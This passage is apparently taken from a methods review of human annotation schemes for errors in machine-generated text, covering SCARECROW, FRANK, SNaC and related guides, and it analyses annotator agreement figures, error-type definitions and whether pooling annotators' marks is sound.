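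The researchers warned that alpha "may be deceptively high" for rare types, since 99 percent of words carry no Bad Math mark and workers agree about nearly all of those. This would explain high raw agreement, but it is an odd explanation for high alpha, because alpha corrects for chance and normally falls when marks are rare, as it did for Ana and Ben.

The simpler explanation, which Goyal and colleagues give in a footnote, is the missing correction for chance. They recalculated agreement using three randomly chosen annotators and got an average alpha of 0.14, with an average of only 0.05 for the five lowest types. Using three annotators instead of ten should change alpha little, because it averages over pairs of annotators.

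The two-agree rate for Encyclopedic points the same way. Take 100 words that at least one of the ten workers marked. Only one person marked 88 of them, and suppose exactly two people marked each of the other 12. Ten people form 45 pairs. A word with one mark splits 9 of those pairs, and a word with two marks splits 16, so the number of disagreements is 88 × 9 + 12 × 16 = 984. The workers made 112 marks in all. Scattered at random over a long text, these would almost never fall on the same word, so each would split 9 pairs, for 1,008 disagreements:

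alpha = 1 − 984 ÷ 1,008 = 0.02

Even if all ten workers had marked each of the 12 shared words, alpha would reach only 0.58. Dou and colleagues instead calculated alpha for each paragraph and averaged the results. Counting unmarked paragraphs as perfect agreement could also have raised the average. Either way, 0.98 is not evidence that people agreed about which claims were false.

An alpha of 0.14 is low by any convention, but the dataset can still be useful. With agreement this low, one person's mark is weak evidence that another person would mark the same words with the same type. Some of the disagreement may be over which type to choose or where the span begins and ends. Dou and colleagues did not merge types or widen spans before calculating agreement, so their figures can't show how often workers noticed the same problem but recorded it differently.

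### Types that depend on the reader's knowledge

For claims about the world, the correct type depends on the annotator as well as the text. A worker who knows that Justin Trudeau led Canada marks "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau" as Encyclopedic, while one who has never heard of him marks it as Needs Google. Both followed the instructions and noticed the same claim, but they count as disagreeing in any agreement score calculated by type.

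Dou and colleagues told workers not to look up anything they marked as Needs Google, because the task was to classify problems rather than check facts. On the project page, *Scarecrow*, they describe the type as a fact or figure that "you suspect might be true" but would have to search for. The category therefore inevitably includes both false claims that sound plausible and true claims that the worker doesn't know.

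Annotators marked most checkable claims as Needs Google. In the samples of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, the ten workers together made an average of 483 Needs Google marks and 14 Encyclopedic marks. Human-written paragraphs had the most words marked as Needs Google and Technical Jargon, since real news is full of names, dates, job titles and specialist terms. A high Needs Google count indicates that a text makes many specific claims, but it doesn't measure how many of them are wrong.

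Results from an automatic detector are further evidence that Needs Google depends on the form of a claim. Dou and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on the pooled marks and tested it on 100 texts. It found 96 percent of the words marked Needs Google, with a precision of 0.59, but none of those marked Encyclopedic. A detector can spot names and numbers from the text alone, but it has to know the facts to recognize a false claim. Encyclopedic marks were also rare in the training data, which probably contributed to the misses.

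Technical Jargon also depends on the reader. An engineer would not mark "photovoltaic", and a distiller would not mark "mash". The remark about the Sicilian restaurant suggests that people disagree about what counts as common knowledge, which Commonsense is supposed to rest on. Commonsense and Encyclopedic, the two types that require workers to spot falsehoods from their own knowledge, have the lowest precision and recall in the table.

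Annotators would still disagree on these types if the wording were clearer, because the definitions refer to what each person knows. A guide could let annotators look claims up, though this would take much more time. It could also have them mark every claim that needs checking and let someone else judge whether it is true. Dou and colleagues come close to the second option when they suggest using the Needs Google spans as a starting point for finding evidence.

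### The types and newer models

SCARECROW's types reflect the mistakes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several are less useful for newer models. Grammar and Usage was already rarely needed by 2023, when Hosking and colleagues' annotators found almost no grammar or spelling errors. Off-Prompt suited models that simply continued a text and often strayed from the prompt. Workers in the SCARECROW study marked it more often than any other type in human writing, but Dou and colleagues suspected that many of those marks were false alarms.

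Repetition has lasted longer. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues asked a later version of GPT-3 to complete three stories in 500 words each, and found that repetition was the main flaw. One story, about a painter who borrows money to move to London, returns to the loan twice and retells what followed. Three stories are only an illustration, but *Thomson* (2026), which includes a method for scoring model-written reports, notes that experts consistently criticize every tested model for a lack of conciseness, although it is rarely their main concern. Much of this wordiness would fall outside SCARECROW's Redundant category, which excludes padding that isn't repetitive.

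Self-Contradiction is still a real flaw, but a single paragraph is now too short to find it in. Dou and colleagues limited continuations to 80–145 tokens to keep the task manageable. In GPT-5's long stories, Li and colleagues' automatic checker found about one contradiction per 100,000 words. Even if both contradictory statements always fell within the same 100-word paragraph, annotators would have to read about a thousand paragraphs to find one contradiction.

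Factual types have become more important, but recent guides tend to define them differently. Kasner and colleagues, whose annotators marked texts generated from data, used the categories Contradictory, Not Checkable, Misleading, Incoherent, Repetitive and Other. Most of these resemble SCARECROW types, but annotators judge the factual ones against the input data. They don't need to know about the weather to judge whether a forecast contradicts the data or contains something the data cannot confirm. Annotators of open-ended text can't use this method because there is no such input.

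*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* goes further, with four error types: Incorrect Fact, Not Checkable, Misleading and Other. Annotators would have to mark any incoherent or repetitive passage as Other. Three of the project's researchers did the annotation because they considered the task too complex for crowd workers. SCARECROW was based on the opposite assumption, that laypeople could find the flaws worth counting after an hour or two of training.

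SCARECROW has no type for omissions, because an annotator cannot highlight text that isn't there. Yet completeness gets about 40 percent of the weight in the overall score in *Thomson*, compared with 35 percent for factuality and only 5 percent for coherence. Dou and colleagues recognized that tasks with required content would need an omission type, and suggested having annotators mark the missing parts in the source.

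Complaints about style are even harder to place in SCARECROW. A vague or inflated sentence can be grammatical, consistent and clear, so an annotator could read it correctly and mark nothing. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) sorts edits to AI-written prose into types such as cliché, purple prose, unnecessary exposition and awkward phrasing. The "slop" taxonomy used by Shaib and colleagues' copy-editors also addresses this kind of weakness. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collects the labels people use when they identify writing as AI-generated, several of which are Wikipedia shortcuts. Sixteen of the labels concern the quality of the content, including puffery, "Fake Profundity", superficial analysis and vague attributions of opinion. Of these sixteen, only the label for repeated information has an obvious counterpart in SCARECROW.

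## Flaw types for unsupported claims in summaries: FRANK and related schemes

Annotators who check a summary against its source have to classify each mismatch they find. The simplest widely used scheme has two types.

### Contradictions and additions

Maynez and colleagues sort unsupported words by where their content came from. An intrinsic error misuses material from the article, while an extrinsic error brings in material from outside it. One machine summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith begins "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor but does not say that Khan held it, so the error is intrinsic. Another summary calls Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the name Nigel does not come from the article.

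Intrinsic errors correspond roughly to contradictions of the source, and extrinsic errors to additions. Suppose an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without saying that Obama holds it. A journalist who writes "President Obama" has made an intrinsic error under this definition, although the phrase is true and doesn't contradict the article. The extrinsic error "Nigel" does contradict the article, which calls the man Zac.

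After two pilot rounds, three trained annotators applied the two labels to 2,500 one-sentence summaries. For each of 500 BBC articles, they read the journalist's summary and one from each of four models. Depending on the model, 17 to 20 percent of summaries had at least one word that all three annotators labeled as intrinsic, and 63 to 72 percent had at least one that all three labeled as extrinsic. For the journalists' summaries, the figures were 7 and 73 percent.

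Fleiss' kappa for the three labels on each word (supported, intrinsic or extrinsic) was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on who wrote the summaries. This is far above the average of 0.14 that Goyal and colleagues calculated for SCARECROW. The annotators had fewer labels to choose from, more training and a source to check. Errors were also common, so rare labels did not lower kappa. In one model's summaries, each annotator marked about eight words per sentence as extrinsic, not counting intrinsic errors.

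Agreement was higher still when the annotators, who could search the web, judged whether the unsupported summaries were true. Kappa was between 0.88 and 0.91, even though the great majority of the summaries were false, which tends to lower kappa. The task was easier in one respect, because annotators gave one verdict per sentence and did not mark spans. Still, the result suggests that people can agree about facts if the guide lets them look things up, which SCARECROW's guide did not.

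### FRANK's seven types

Pagnoni and colleagues designed FRANK to identify which part of a statement is wrong. Three of its error types come from frame semantics, a theory that treats a sentence as a description of an event or state. Each description has a predicate, usually a verb, and core participants, such as who approved what. It may also have details such as when and where. Two more types come from discourse analysis, the study of how sentences connect. The last two cover statements that a reader cannot check against the source.

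The paper illustrates the types with a short text about vaccines. According to the text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014. Scientists first had to sequence Ebola's DNA, then identify possible vaccines and finally show successful trials. Scientists say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although trials have started.

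| Type | Faulty summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." | The FDA approved it. |
| Entity | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." | The approval was for the Ebola vaccine. |
| Circumstance | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." | The year is that of the outbreak. |
| Coreference | After a sentence about the approval: "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely" | The summary has not mentioned anyone "they" could refer to. |
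| Discourse Link | Scientists "show successful human trials, then sequence the DNA of the virus" | The steps are in the wrong order. |
| Out of Article | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." | The source does not mention China. |
| Grammatical | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." | The sentence has no clear meaning. |

Annotators use the Grammatical type only when a mistake destroys the meaning, and they ignore minor slips. They can also choose "Other".

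Most of these types describe which part of the sentence is wrong, so a single type can include both intrinsic and extrinsic errors. The Circumstance example is intrinsic because the year 2014 appears in the source. If the summary had said 2017, the year would be both a wrong circumstance and information from outside the article, so an annotator could defend either label. The sentence about China is similarly ambiguous. The source states that trials have started but not who started them, so an annotator might mark only the entity as wrong.

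### Two questions for each sentence

Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw each sentence within its whole summary, judged whether it was factual and, if not, chose one or more error types. Five models each wrote summaries of about three sentences for 250 CNN and Daily Mail articles, and four models each wrote one-sentence summaries for 250 BBC articles from the XSum collection. The resulting 2,250 summaries contained 4,942 sentences.

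| Comparison | Items | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers, factual or not | 4,942 sentences | 0.58 |
| Three workers, which type | Sentences that all three called non-factual | 0.39 |
| Majority of three workers and one expert | 201 items | 0.86 |

The 0.39 comes from favorable cases, since it leaves out every sentence that even one worker accepted. But some of the disagreement may not be real, because a sentence can contain several errors and workers recorded types without marking spans. Two workers who chose different types may each have been right about different words. Marking spans, or splitting sentences into smaller claims, would show which disagreements are real.

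The 0.58 and the 0.86 look hard to reconcile, but the same workers could easily produce both. On the first question, an average of 91 percent of the workers sided with the majority. With three workers, this means that about 73 percent of the sentences had unanimous verdicts and 27 percent had a two-to-one split, so any two workers agreed on about 82 percent. Suppose that each worker independently gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. Two workers then agree with this frequency:

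0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

The majority is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If 26 percent of the sentences are non-factual, which fits the published agreement figures, the kappas come out as follows.

| Hypothetical comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers | 82% | 0.58 |
| One worker and a flawless expert | 90% | 0.75 |
| Majority of three and a flawless expert | 97% | 0.93 |

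The actual majority vote reached 0.86 rather than 0.93. The workers may have made some of the same mistakes, the expert may have made some, or the gap may be due to chance in the sample. Because 0.86 describes a vote among three people, a project with one annotator per text should expect lower agreement. Pagnoni and colleagues also report the figure as agreement on the yes-or-no decision, so it doesn't cover agreement on error types.

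The expert check was also narrow for its size, because its 201 items probably come from just 20 articles. Pagnoni and colleagues say the items come from 20 summaries, but 20 summaries would contain only about 40 sentences. Taking every model's summary of ten articles from each collection would give about 198 sentences.

Workers disagreed both because some missed errors and because they classified the same error differently. Pagnoni and colleagues looked at cases where two workers chose the same error type and the third did not. For every type except Out of Article, the third worker had often found no error. With coreference errors, this happened about 70 percent of the time. Workers who have just read "Scientists say" in the article know who "they" refers to in the summary, and don't notice that the summary never mentions scientists. They kept missing such errors even though the instructions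 described this situation, so clearer instructions are unlikely to be enough to fix the problem.

Workers also labeled some Predicate and Circumstance errors as Out of Article, because they disagreed about whether a statement was wrong or merely impossible to verify. A rule might help more here, such as reserving Circumstance for details that contradict the article and Out of Article for details that the article doesn't mention.

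Workers labeled only about 1 percent of the errors "Other", which Pagnoni and colleagues take as evidence that the list is complete. This shows that workers could nearly always find a label that seemed to fit, but they often chose different labels, as the kappa of 0.39 indicates.

### Whether types make the verdict more objective

Pagnoni and colleagues argue that breaking factuality into well-defined types makes the final yes-or-no decision more objective. This is plausible, because someone who has studied the types knows, for instance, that a pronoun without a referent counts as an error. As evidence, they compare the 0.86 with lower figures from an earlier study that didn't use types.

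In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers whether each sentence was "correct given the information in the article". The workers could answer correct, incorrect or unclear. Two annotators from the researchers' lab labeled the same 140 sentences, from 50 summaries, and merged their labels into a gold standard. The researchers collected 14 crowd labels per sentence and combined them with a statistical model that accounts for each worker's reliability. Kappa between the combined and gold labels was 0.65 with three workers, according to Pagnoni and colleagues, and levelled off at 0.74 with nine.

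The two studies differ in much more than the list of types. Falke and colleagues' workers had no training, whereas FRANK's workers completed a tutorial, passed a test and faced hidden checks during the work. Two people produced the gold labels in one study and one person did in the other, and the researchers combined the crowd's answers differently.

Different proportions of incorrect sentences could account for much of the gap. Most of the sentences that Falke and colleagues used were correct, whereas FRANK includes the XSum summaries, 92 percent of which contained an error. If a group's combined verdict is right for 95 percent of sentences in both studies, its kappa against a perfect expert is 0.87 when 26 percent of the sentences are non-factual, but 0.76 when only 10 percent are. These values are close to the best published figures, 0.86 and 0.74, even though the group is equally accurate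 in both cases.

FRANK's workers gave their yes-or-no verdict before they chose a type, so any benefit from the types must come mainly from having learned them, and the tutorial also taught much else. The study by Maynez and colleagues is another reason to doubt that benefit. Its annotators used only two types, and individuals agreed with each other more than FRANK's workers did on the simpler yes-or-no question. The studies scored different units, so this doesn't show that fewer types are better, but good agreement evidently doesn't require a long list.

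A fair test would randomly assign similar workers to a guide with the seven types or one with a plain definition of factual consistency. Both groups would get equally long training and the same summaries, and the researchers would compare their verdicts with gold labels from a third group. Pagnoni and colleagues did not run such a trial. Their results support the more modest conclusion that the majority vote of trained and screened workers can match an expert's yes-or-no verdicts well.

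### Merging the types

Error types can help developers see what to fix, even if they don't improve judgments of whether a claim is supported. *FRSUM* (2022), a training method meant to make summaries more faithful, targeted wrong entities and wrong numbers. Two professional annotators used a version of FRANK reduced to five types to count errors in 100 summaries each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. On CNN/Daily Mail, targeted errors fell by 49 percent and all errors by 42 percent. On XSum, the reductions were 18 and 11 percent.

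Combining labels from different schemes causes problems. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) pooled nine datasets of summaries that people had checked for factual consistency, and converted the error types recorded in four of them into one scheme. The scheme keeps the division into intrinsic and extrinsic errors, and divides each by whether the error is in a noun phrase or a predicate. Two more labels cover sentences that are entirely wrong.

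FRANK was the hardest of the four to convert. Tang and colleagues classed its Entity errors as extrinsic, but FRANK's own example does not fit, because the COVID-19 vaccine appears in the source. The evaluation of *FRSUM* instead takes this type to cover entities that are in the article. After inspecting a sample, Tang and colleagues concluded that an Entity error can be extrinsic or intrinsic. Out of Article was also ambiguous, since it could refer to a noun phrase or a predicate.

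Merging error types can also hide useful information. The new scheme combines FRANK's Coreference errors with other intrinsic noun-phrase errors. Yet coreference errors were the most common type in the BART summaries in FRANK, and the type that workers most often missed. BART was one of the stronger models of the time.

More worryingly, the datasets sometimes conflicted on whether a summary contained any error. While removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues found 98 summaries with opposite verdicts in FRANK and in the data from Maynez and colleagues. FRANK contains only 1,000 XSum summaries, so the conflict affects at least about a tenth of the shared summaries. These conflicts arose even though each team had reached moderate or good agreement among its own annotators. Tang and colleagues settled these cases by their own judgement.

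Tang and colleagues found datasets with marked words or spans easier to convert than FRANK, which labels whole sentences. A later researcher can look at a marked span and assign it a new type. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that human labels below the sentence level were also better than whole-sentence labels for training automatic detectors. If a project has to choose between precise spans and many error types, marking spans with two or three broad types will probably serve later users better than attaching many types to whole sentences.

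The same difficulties arise outside summarization. Huidrom and Belz (2022), in *A Survey of Error Annotation Schemes for Human and Machine Generated Text*, compared 22 schemes, many of them for translation or language learners' writing. Half of the papers named error types without defining them. Only two had compatible definitions, and those shared a first author. The survey does not include FRANK or SCARECROW, so its proportions may not hold for schemes like these.

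Huidrom and Belz found that error schemes overlap only at a general level. Many separate content errors from language errors, and the usual content errors are addition, omission, substitution and repetition. Even these names can have different meanings across schemes. In the survey, an addition is content with no counterpart in the input. PolyTope, a summarization scheme from 2020, separates addition from unsupported content, and Tang and colleagues counted summaries labeled with addition as factually consistent.

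FRANK's types cover additions and substitutions but not omissions, because a summary can leave out something important and still be faithful. Annotators can record omissions by marking the source, as Dou and colleagues suggested. Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024) tried this with short texts generated from structured facts in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*. Fifteen annotators marked omissions in the input, and additions and repetitions in the output. Each text had only one annotator, so the study has no agreement figure.

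That guide had no label for substitution, so if a system got a hotel's name wrong, annotators marked the correct name as an omission and the wrong one as an addition. The numbers of omissions and additions had a correlation of 0.72 across 15 systems. Huidrom and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of error may have a common cause, but the marking rule alone would produce some of this correlation, because every substitution raises both counts.

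The error rates in FRANK and the pooled datasets are out of date because the summaries came from models that predate ChatGPT. Tang and colleagues urged others to annotate summaries by large language models. Recent guides for checking such models' output against a source tend to use broad types. The labels "Incorrect Fact" and "Not Checkable", from the 2026 guide for texts generated from data, would also work on the vaccine summaries. An annotator would mark "rejected" and "2014" as incorrect and the claim about China as not checkable, without deciding which part of the sentence was wrong.

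## Flaw types for incoherence in long summaries: SNaC

A summary can be faithful in every sentence and still be hard to follow because it never explains who someone is or how one scene leads to the next. Annotators find this kind of flaw harder to mark than an unsupported claim. They can check a claim by looking for a line in the source that contradicts it, but a missing explanation has no matching passage, so they have to judge whether a reader would need it.

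Readers differ in how coherent they find a text. Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023), in *CoheSentia*, attribute this to differences in knowledge and expectations, and to people's ability to make sense of incoherent text. A reader who fills a gap without noticing it won't mark it. In *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (Nedoluzhko, Zikánová and colleagues, 2026), several people annotated how parts of Czech texts connect, and their agreement was only about 60 to 65 percent.

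Claims about stories are also somewhat open to interpretation. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025), all three annotators gave the same faithfulness verdict on 73 percent of the claims in model-written story summaries. But those annotators could settle many of their doubts by rereading the story.

### The seven types

Goyal and colleagues designed SNaC (Summary Narrative Coherence) for summaries of books and films that were about 35 or 40 sentences long. Two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained for the task wrote the book summaries, and a model based on BART wrote the film summaries. The book summaries covered the important events but read like a list.

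The taxonomy draws on three conditions for coherence the linguist Tanya Reinhart set out in 1980: sentences must connect to each other, not contradict each other, and be relevant to the topic. The examples below come from a summary of a novel about John Fenwick, a painter. In the summary so far, he has borrowed money from a Mr. Morrison, moved to London and fallen for a Madame de Pastourelles.

| Group | Type | What the annotator marks | Example |
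|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence errors | New character without introduction | A person who appears with no background or relation to the other characters | "Lord Findon" |
| | Missing reference to an event or object | A first mention worded as if the reader already knew about it | "her husband's suicide", said of Mrs. Morrison |
| | Abrupt scene transition | Whole sentences where the story suddenly shifts | A tramp threatens Fenwick's wife |
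| | Inconsistency | Text that contradicts something in the summary | Fenwick is "In Paris", though he has moved to London |
| Language errors | Repetition | Content that the summary has already given | Madame de Pastourelles is "a beautiful artist" again |
| | Ungrammatical or nonsensical text | Broken grammar or text that makes no sense | "help him help customers" |
| | Unclear coreference | A pronoun that could refer to more than one person or thing | "She", after a sentence about two women |

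For inconsistencies and repetitions, annotators also mark the earlier words that the span contradicts or repeats. The language errors are included mainly so that annotators can label other bad writing. Goyal and colleagues put unclear pronouns in this group because they found that these rarely stopped anyone from following the story. In FRANK, a pronoun without a referent is a factual error.

The paper's main example is a machine summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Miss Manette hears from her bank about her father's property, and hopes to find him in France and "restore him to life". According to Mr. Lorry, he is being held in a Paris house under another name. The next segment opens with "In court, Mr. Darnay is accused of treason." Goyal and colleagues point out four flaws:

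| Words | Type | The reader's question |
|---|---|---|
| "restore him to life" | Missing reference | Is her father ill? |
| "Mr. Lorry" | New character | Who is he? |
| "In court" | Abrupt scene transition | What happened to Miss Manette? |
| "Mr. Darnay" | New character | Who is he? |

A human-written summary of the same events avoids most of these problems in two sentences. It mentions that five years have passed, introduces Charles Darnay as a young Frenchman, and identifies Miss Manette and her father as witnesses at the trial.

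Someone who has read Dickens already knows that Lorry works for the bank and that the father has spent years in prison, so they could easily overlook both gaps. Under SNaC's definitions, famous people don't need an introduction, but there is no such exemption for famous plots. A fifth possible error is the machine summary's claim that the court acquits Darnay after a friend "testifies against him". Testimony against a defendant is a strange reason to acquit him, so an annotator could fairly mark the claim as nonsensical or inconsistent.

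Newer models make fewer language errors but still drop the links between events. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which gives a language model similar flaw types, found that missing details about people, places and objects were the most common flaw in GPT-4's book summaries. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) describes a summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku in which a dragon begins a year-long sleep and then chases a prince. The model had left out the dragon's brothers, who wake him. An annotator using SNaC's list might call this an inconsistency, although the cause is an omission.

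### Marking in order, and training the workers

Annotators worked through each summary in segments of two to four sentences, marking every flaw in one segment before moving to the next. They checked for flaws against the preceding text and the rest of the segment, so they marked a flaw even if a later segment resolved it.

Maimon and Tsarfaty's study offers some support for working in small steps. Trained raters scored 500 short GPT-3 stories for coherence using two methods. In the first, they read the whole story and then scored it. In the second, they judged each sentence as it appeared, chose reasons for any incoherence, and then scored the story. Agreement on the final score (alpha) was 0.66 with the first method and 0.86 with the second. However, the more reasons raters chose, the lower their scores tended to be (correlation −0.89). Listing the flaws may have given everyone the same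 way of arriving at a score, which would raise agreement even if nobody found more flaws.

For SNaC, three experts (the paper's own authors) first made about 700 marks on ten book summaries. The researchers then invited Mechanical Turk workers with experience of similar projects to take a qualification task. The task paid $12 and consisted of detailed instructions and two of the summaries the experts had marked. The researchers compared each worker's marks with the experts' and sent individual feedback.

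Workers disagreed with the experts most about missing references, and often about abrupt scene transitions. To bring the workers' understanding closer to the experts', the researchers gave them a full set of expert marks for one summary. Eleven workers then annotated 150 summaries, with three workers on each, for an average of $12 an hour.

The study had no control group that worked without the feedback or the expert example, so it can't show whether either helped. In the finished data, agreement was still low on the two types that the feedback was meant to clarify, though it might have been even lower without the feedback.

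### Agreement by segment, sentence and word

Alpha varies widely with the question and the unit. The figures in brackets show alpha recalculated after Goyal and colleagues widened overlapping spans to cover the same words.

| What the score compares | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the whole summary, 1 to 5 | 0.19 | – |
| Whether a segment has any coherence error | 0.69 | 0.90 |
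| Whether a sentence has any coherence error | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Words marked as a new character | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Words marked as an abrupt scene transition | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Words marked as an inconsistency | 0.13 (0.21) | 0.18 (0.29) |
| Words marked as a missing reference | 0.10 (0.22) | 0.25 (0.39) |

The segment-level scores overstate how much the annotators agree. Suppose one worker marks only "restore him to life" in the first Manette segment, and another marks only "Mr. Lorry". They have found different flaws of different types, but they count as agreeing that the segment has a coherence error. At the sentence level they disagree twice, because the two spans are in different sentences.

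Correcting for chance doesn't remove this effect, because flaws cluster. In a hypothetical case, half the segments have no flaws and the other half have three each. Two annotators make no false marks, and each has a 50 percent chance of finding any given flaw. Each annotator misses all three flaws in 12.5 percent (0.5³) of the flawed segments and flags the other 87.5 percent. Their kappa by segment is 0.78, but both marked only a third of the flaws that at least one of them marked.

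A larger unit does not always raise agreement, though. Goyal and colleagues estimate that each summary has about 30 coherence errors, so asking whether a whole summary contains an error would nearly always get a "yes" and would not separate good summaries from bad ones. They rated whole summaries on a five-point scale instead, so the rise from 0.19 to 0.69 reflects a different question as well as a smaller unit.

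A fairer comparison is with news summaries, which are about as long as one SNaC segment. Goyal and colleagues converted their existing five-point coherence ratings into yes-or-no judgments, using whichever cutoff gave the highest agreement, and got an alpha of 0.49. SNaC's alpha of 0.69 is clearly higher, but its workers had more specific training. Coherence errors may also be less common in news summaries, which would lower the alpha for those summaries.

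The wider spans help when, for example, one worker marks "suicide" and another marks "her husband's suicide". The two spans share one word of three before the adjustment and all three after it. With the adjustment, the share of marked words chosen by at least two workers rose from 11 to 23 percent for missing references. Differing boundaries therefore caused some of the disagreement, but more than three quarters of the marked words were still marked by only one worker.

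New characters are the easiest type to annotate because the annotator only has to check whether a name is new and whether the text explains who the person is, and a name has obvious boundaries. Scene transitions also have clear boundaries, since annotators mark whole sentences, so the workers' score of 0.30 must come from missed shifts or disagreement about whether a shift is abrupt.

The low agreement on inconsistencies is more surprising, because a contradiction seems less a matter of taste than a missing explanation does. Careless reading is a likely cause. Sclar and colleagues have evidence for this from stories in which they planted contradictions. They used language models to rewrite a story as if a fact from its opening were false, then joined the original opening to the rewritten remainder. Other readers confirmed the contradictions before the researchers used the stories.

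Nine English students then read 50 stories sampled from a collection in which half had a planted contradiction. Their judgments of whether a story had one were 76 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Although the stories averaged only about 730 words, most of the mistakes came from overlooked details, so a more precise definition of inconsistency would not have helped these readers much.

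Disagreement about missing references seems to come more from differing standards. The experts wrote the definition themselves, yet their alpha was only 0.25, or 0.39 with wider spans. Better training might bring crowd workers up to that level, but there is little reason to expect much more.

### Keeping every mark

Like Dou and colleagues with SCARECROW, Goyal and colleagues found that the workers' marks had high precision but low recall, so they pooled the marks instead of taking a vote.

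The obvious objection is that pooling also keeps complaints that no other reader would share. The published figures can't settle this. Goyal and colleagues compared one worker's marks with the combined marks of two others:

| Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| New character | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Abrupt scene transition | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Missing reference | 0.31 | 0.17 |

As with SCARECROW, scoring one worker against several others favors precision, yet precision for missing references is only 0.31. Two very different groups of workers could produce the scores in that row. In the hypothetical case below, the text has 100 real flaws, and workers find them independently.

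| | Workers mark only real flaws | Workers also make many personal complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws each worker finds | 17 | 50 |
| Complaints that nobody else shares, per worker | 0 | 70 |
| Precision against the other two | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Recall against the other two | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Real flaws among the pooled marks | 43 of 43 | 88 of 298 |
| Real flaws among marks by at least two workers | 8 of 8 | 50 of 50 |

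Pooling all the workers' marks makes sense if they mark only real flaws, because a vote would discard most of what they found. But if many of the marks are personal complaints, pooling produces a dataset that is mostly noise. Telling which case applies requires examining the marks that only one worker made.

Goyal and colleagues discuss two of these, from a summary of the story of Gabriel Oak and Bathsheba. The summary says Gabriel's "reputation as a shepherd" makes it hard for him to find work, which is a convincing example of an error because nothing explains why the reputation would hurt him. It also says Bathsheba decides to manage "the farm", but it has not mentioned any farm of hers. A reader might accept this, although it fits the definition of an error. Two chosen examples don't give an error rate, and the paper does not report how many of the single marks were valid.

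Chang and colleagues did check such marks. Their annotators highlighted confusing spans in GPT-4's summaries and wrote a question about each, and other annotators agreed that 79.7 percent of the spans were confusing. That is encouraging for pooling, although a written question probably makes a problem easier to see, and the annotators were experienced proofreaders. If the rate were similar for SNaC, pooling would be the better choice for training a detector or finding out what kinds of flaw a model produces, but about one mark in five would still be disputed.

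Pooling also can't recover flaws that all three workers missed. Goyal and colleagues noticed that workers were more likely to skip a coherence error, such as a missing reference, when the same text had bad grammar, particularly in summaries by the smaller GPT-3 model. The counts therefore probably understate how incoherent that model's summaries were. A project that pools its marks can record how many people made each one, so that later users who need cleaner labels can drop those that too few people made.

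## Revising the guidelines and asking smaller questions

Researchers often test a guide in a pilot and rewrite it before they collect the full dataset, as Dou and colleagues did with SCARECROW. They can also ask annotators about a clause or a single fact instead of a whole text.

### Rulings on borderline cases

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had people mark unsupported words in texts by Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The model had written news summaries, chat replies that were supposed to use one given fact, and restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes. Seventeen annotators first completed a pilot of 50 annotations per task. The researchers then looked for common mistakes and disagreements, revised the guide, and had three people annotate every text from scratch.

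The revised guide contains many rulings on borderline cases. A summary may change "is" to "was" when it reports what someone said. If an article gives a storm forecast and later corrects it, a summary that repeats the old forecast must make clear that it was the initial one. A restaurant that charges more than £30 does not necessarily have "high prices".

Some of these rulings are conventions that a reader could not guess. In a chat about bowling, the given fact is that three strikes in a row make a "turkey". If a reply uses this fact and also remarks that bowling a turkey is "pretty hard", annotators ignore the remark, but they mark the whole reply if it contains only the remark. A rule like this can make annotators' labels match without helping them notice more errors.

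With the revised guide, Fleiss' kappa for whether a text contained any unsupported words was 0.39 for news summaries, 0.50 for chat replies and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions. CH-Wang and colleagues give no kappa for the pilot, so it is unclear from these figures whether the revision raised agreement. The differences between tasks are also weak evidence about the guide. In the final labels, 28 percent of the summaries had an unsupported span, compared with 54 percent of the restaurant descriptions. If individual annotators flagged texts at those rates, any two of them agreed on about 75 percent of the summaries and 78 percent of the descriptions, and much of the gap in kappa comes from errors being rarer in the summaries.

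Annotators had to mark the smallest span that would need changing, but one marked "high" where another marked "high rated". The revised guidelines evidently did not settle where spans begin and end.

The study's only measure of detection comes from another professional annotator, who studied the finished labels for other texts, received feedback on a practice round and then labeled the test texts. Against the majority labels, this person's F1 for flagging texts was 0.55 for summaries, 0.89 for replies and 0.79 for descriptions. Flagging texts at random, at the most favorable rate, scores 0.43, 0.79 and 0.71, which is only 0.08 to 0.12 lower. The test would also penalize an annotator for finding an error that most of the original annotators had missed. Nobody took the same test with the old guide, so the results can't show whether the revision improved detection.

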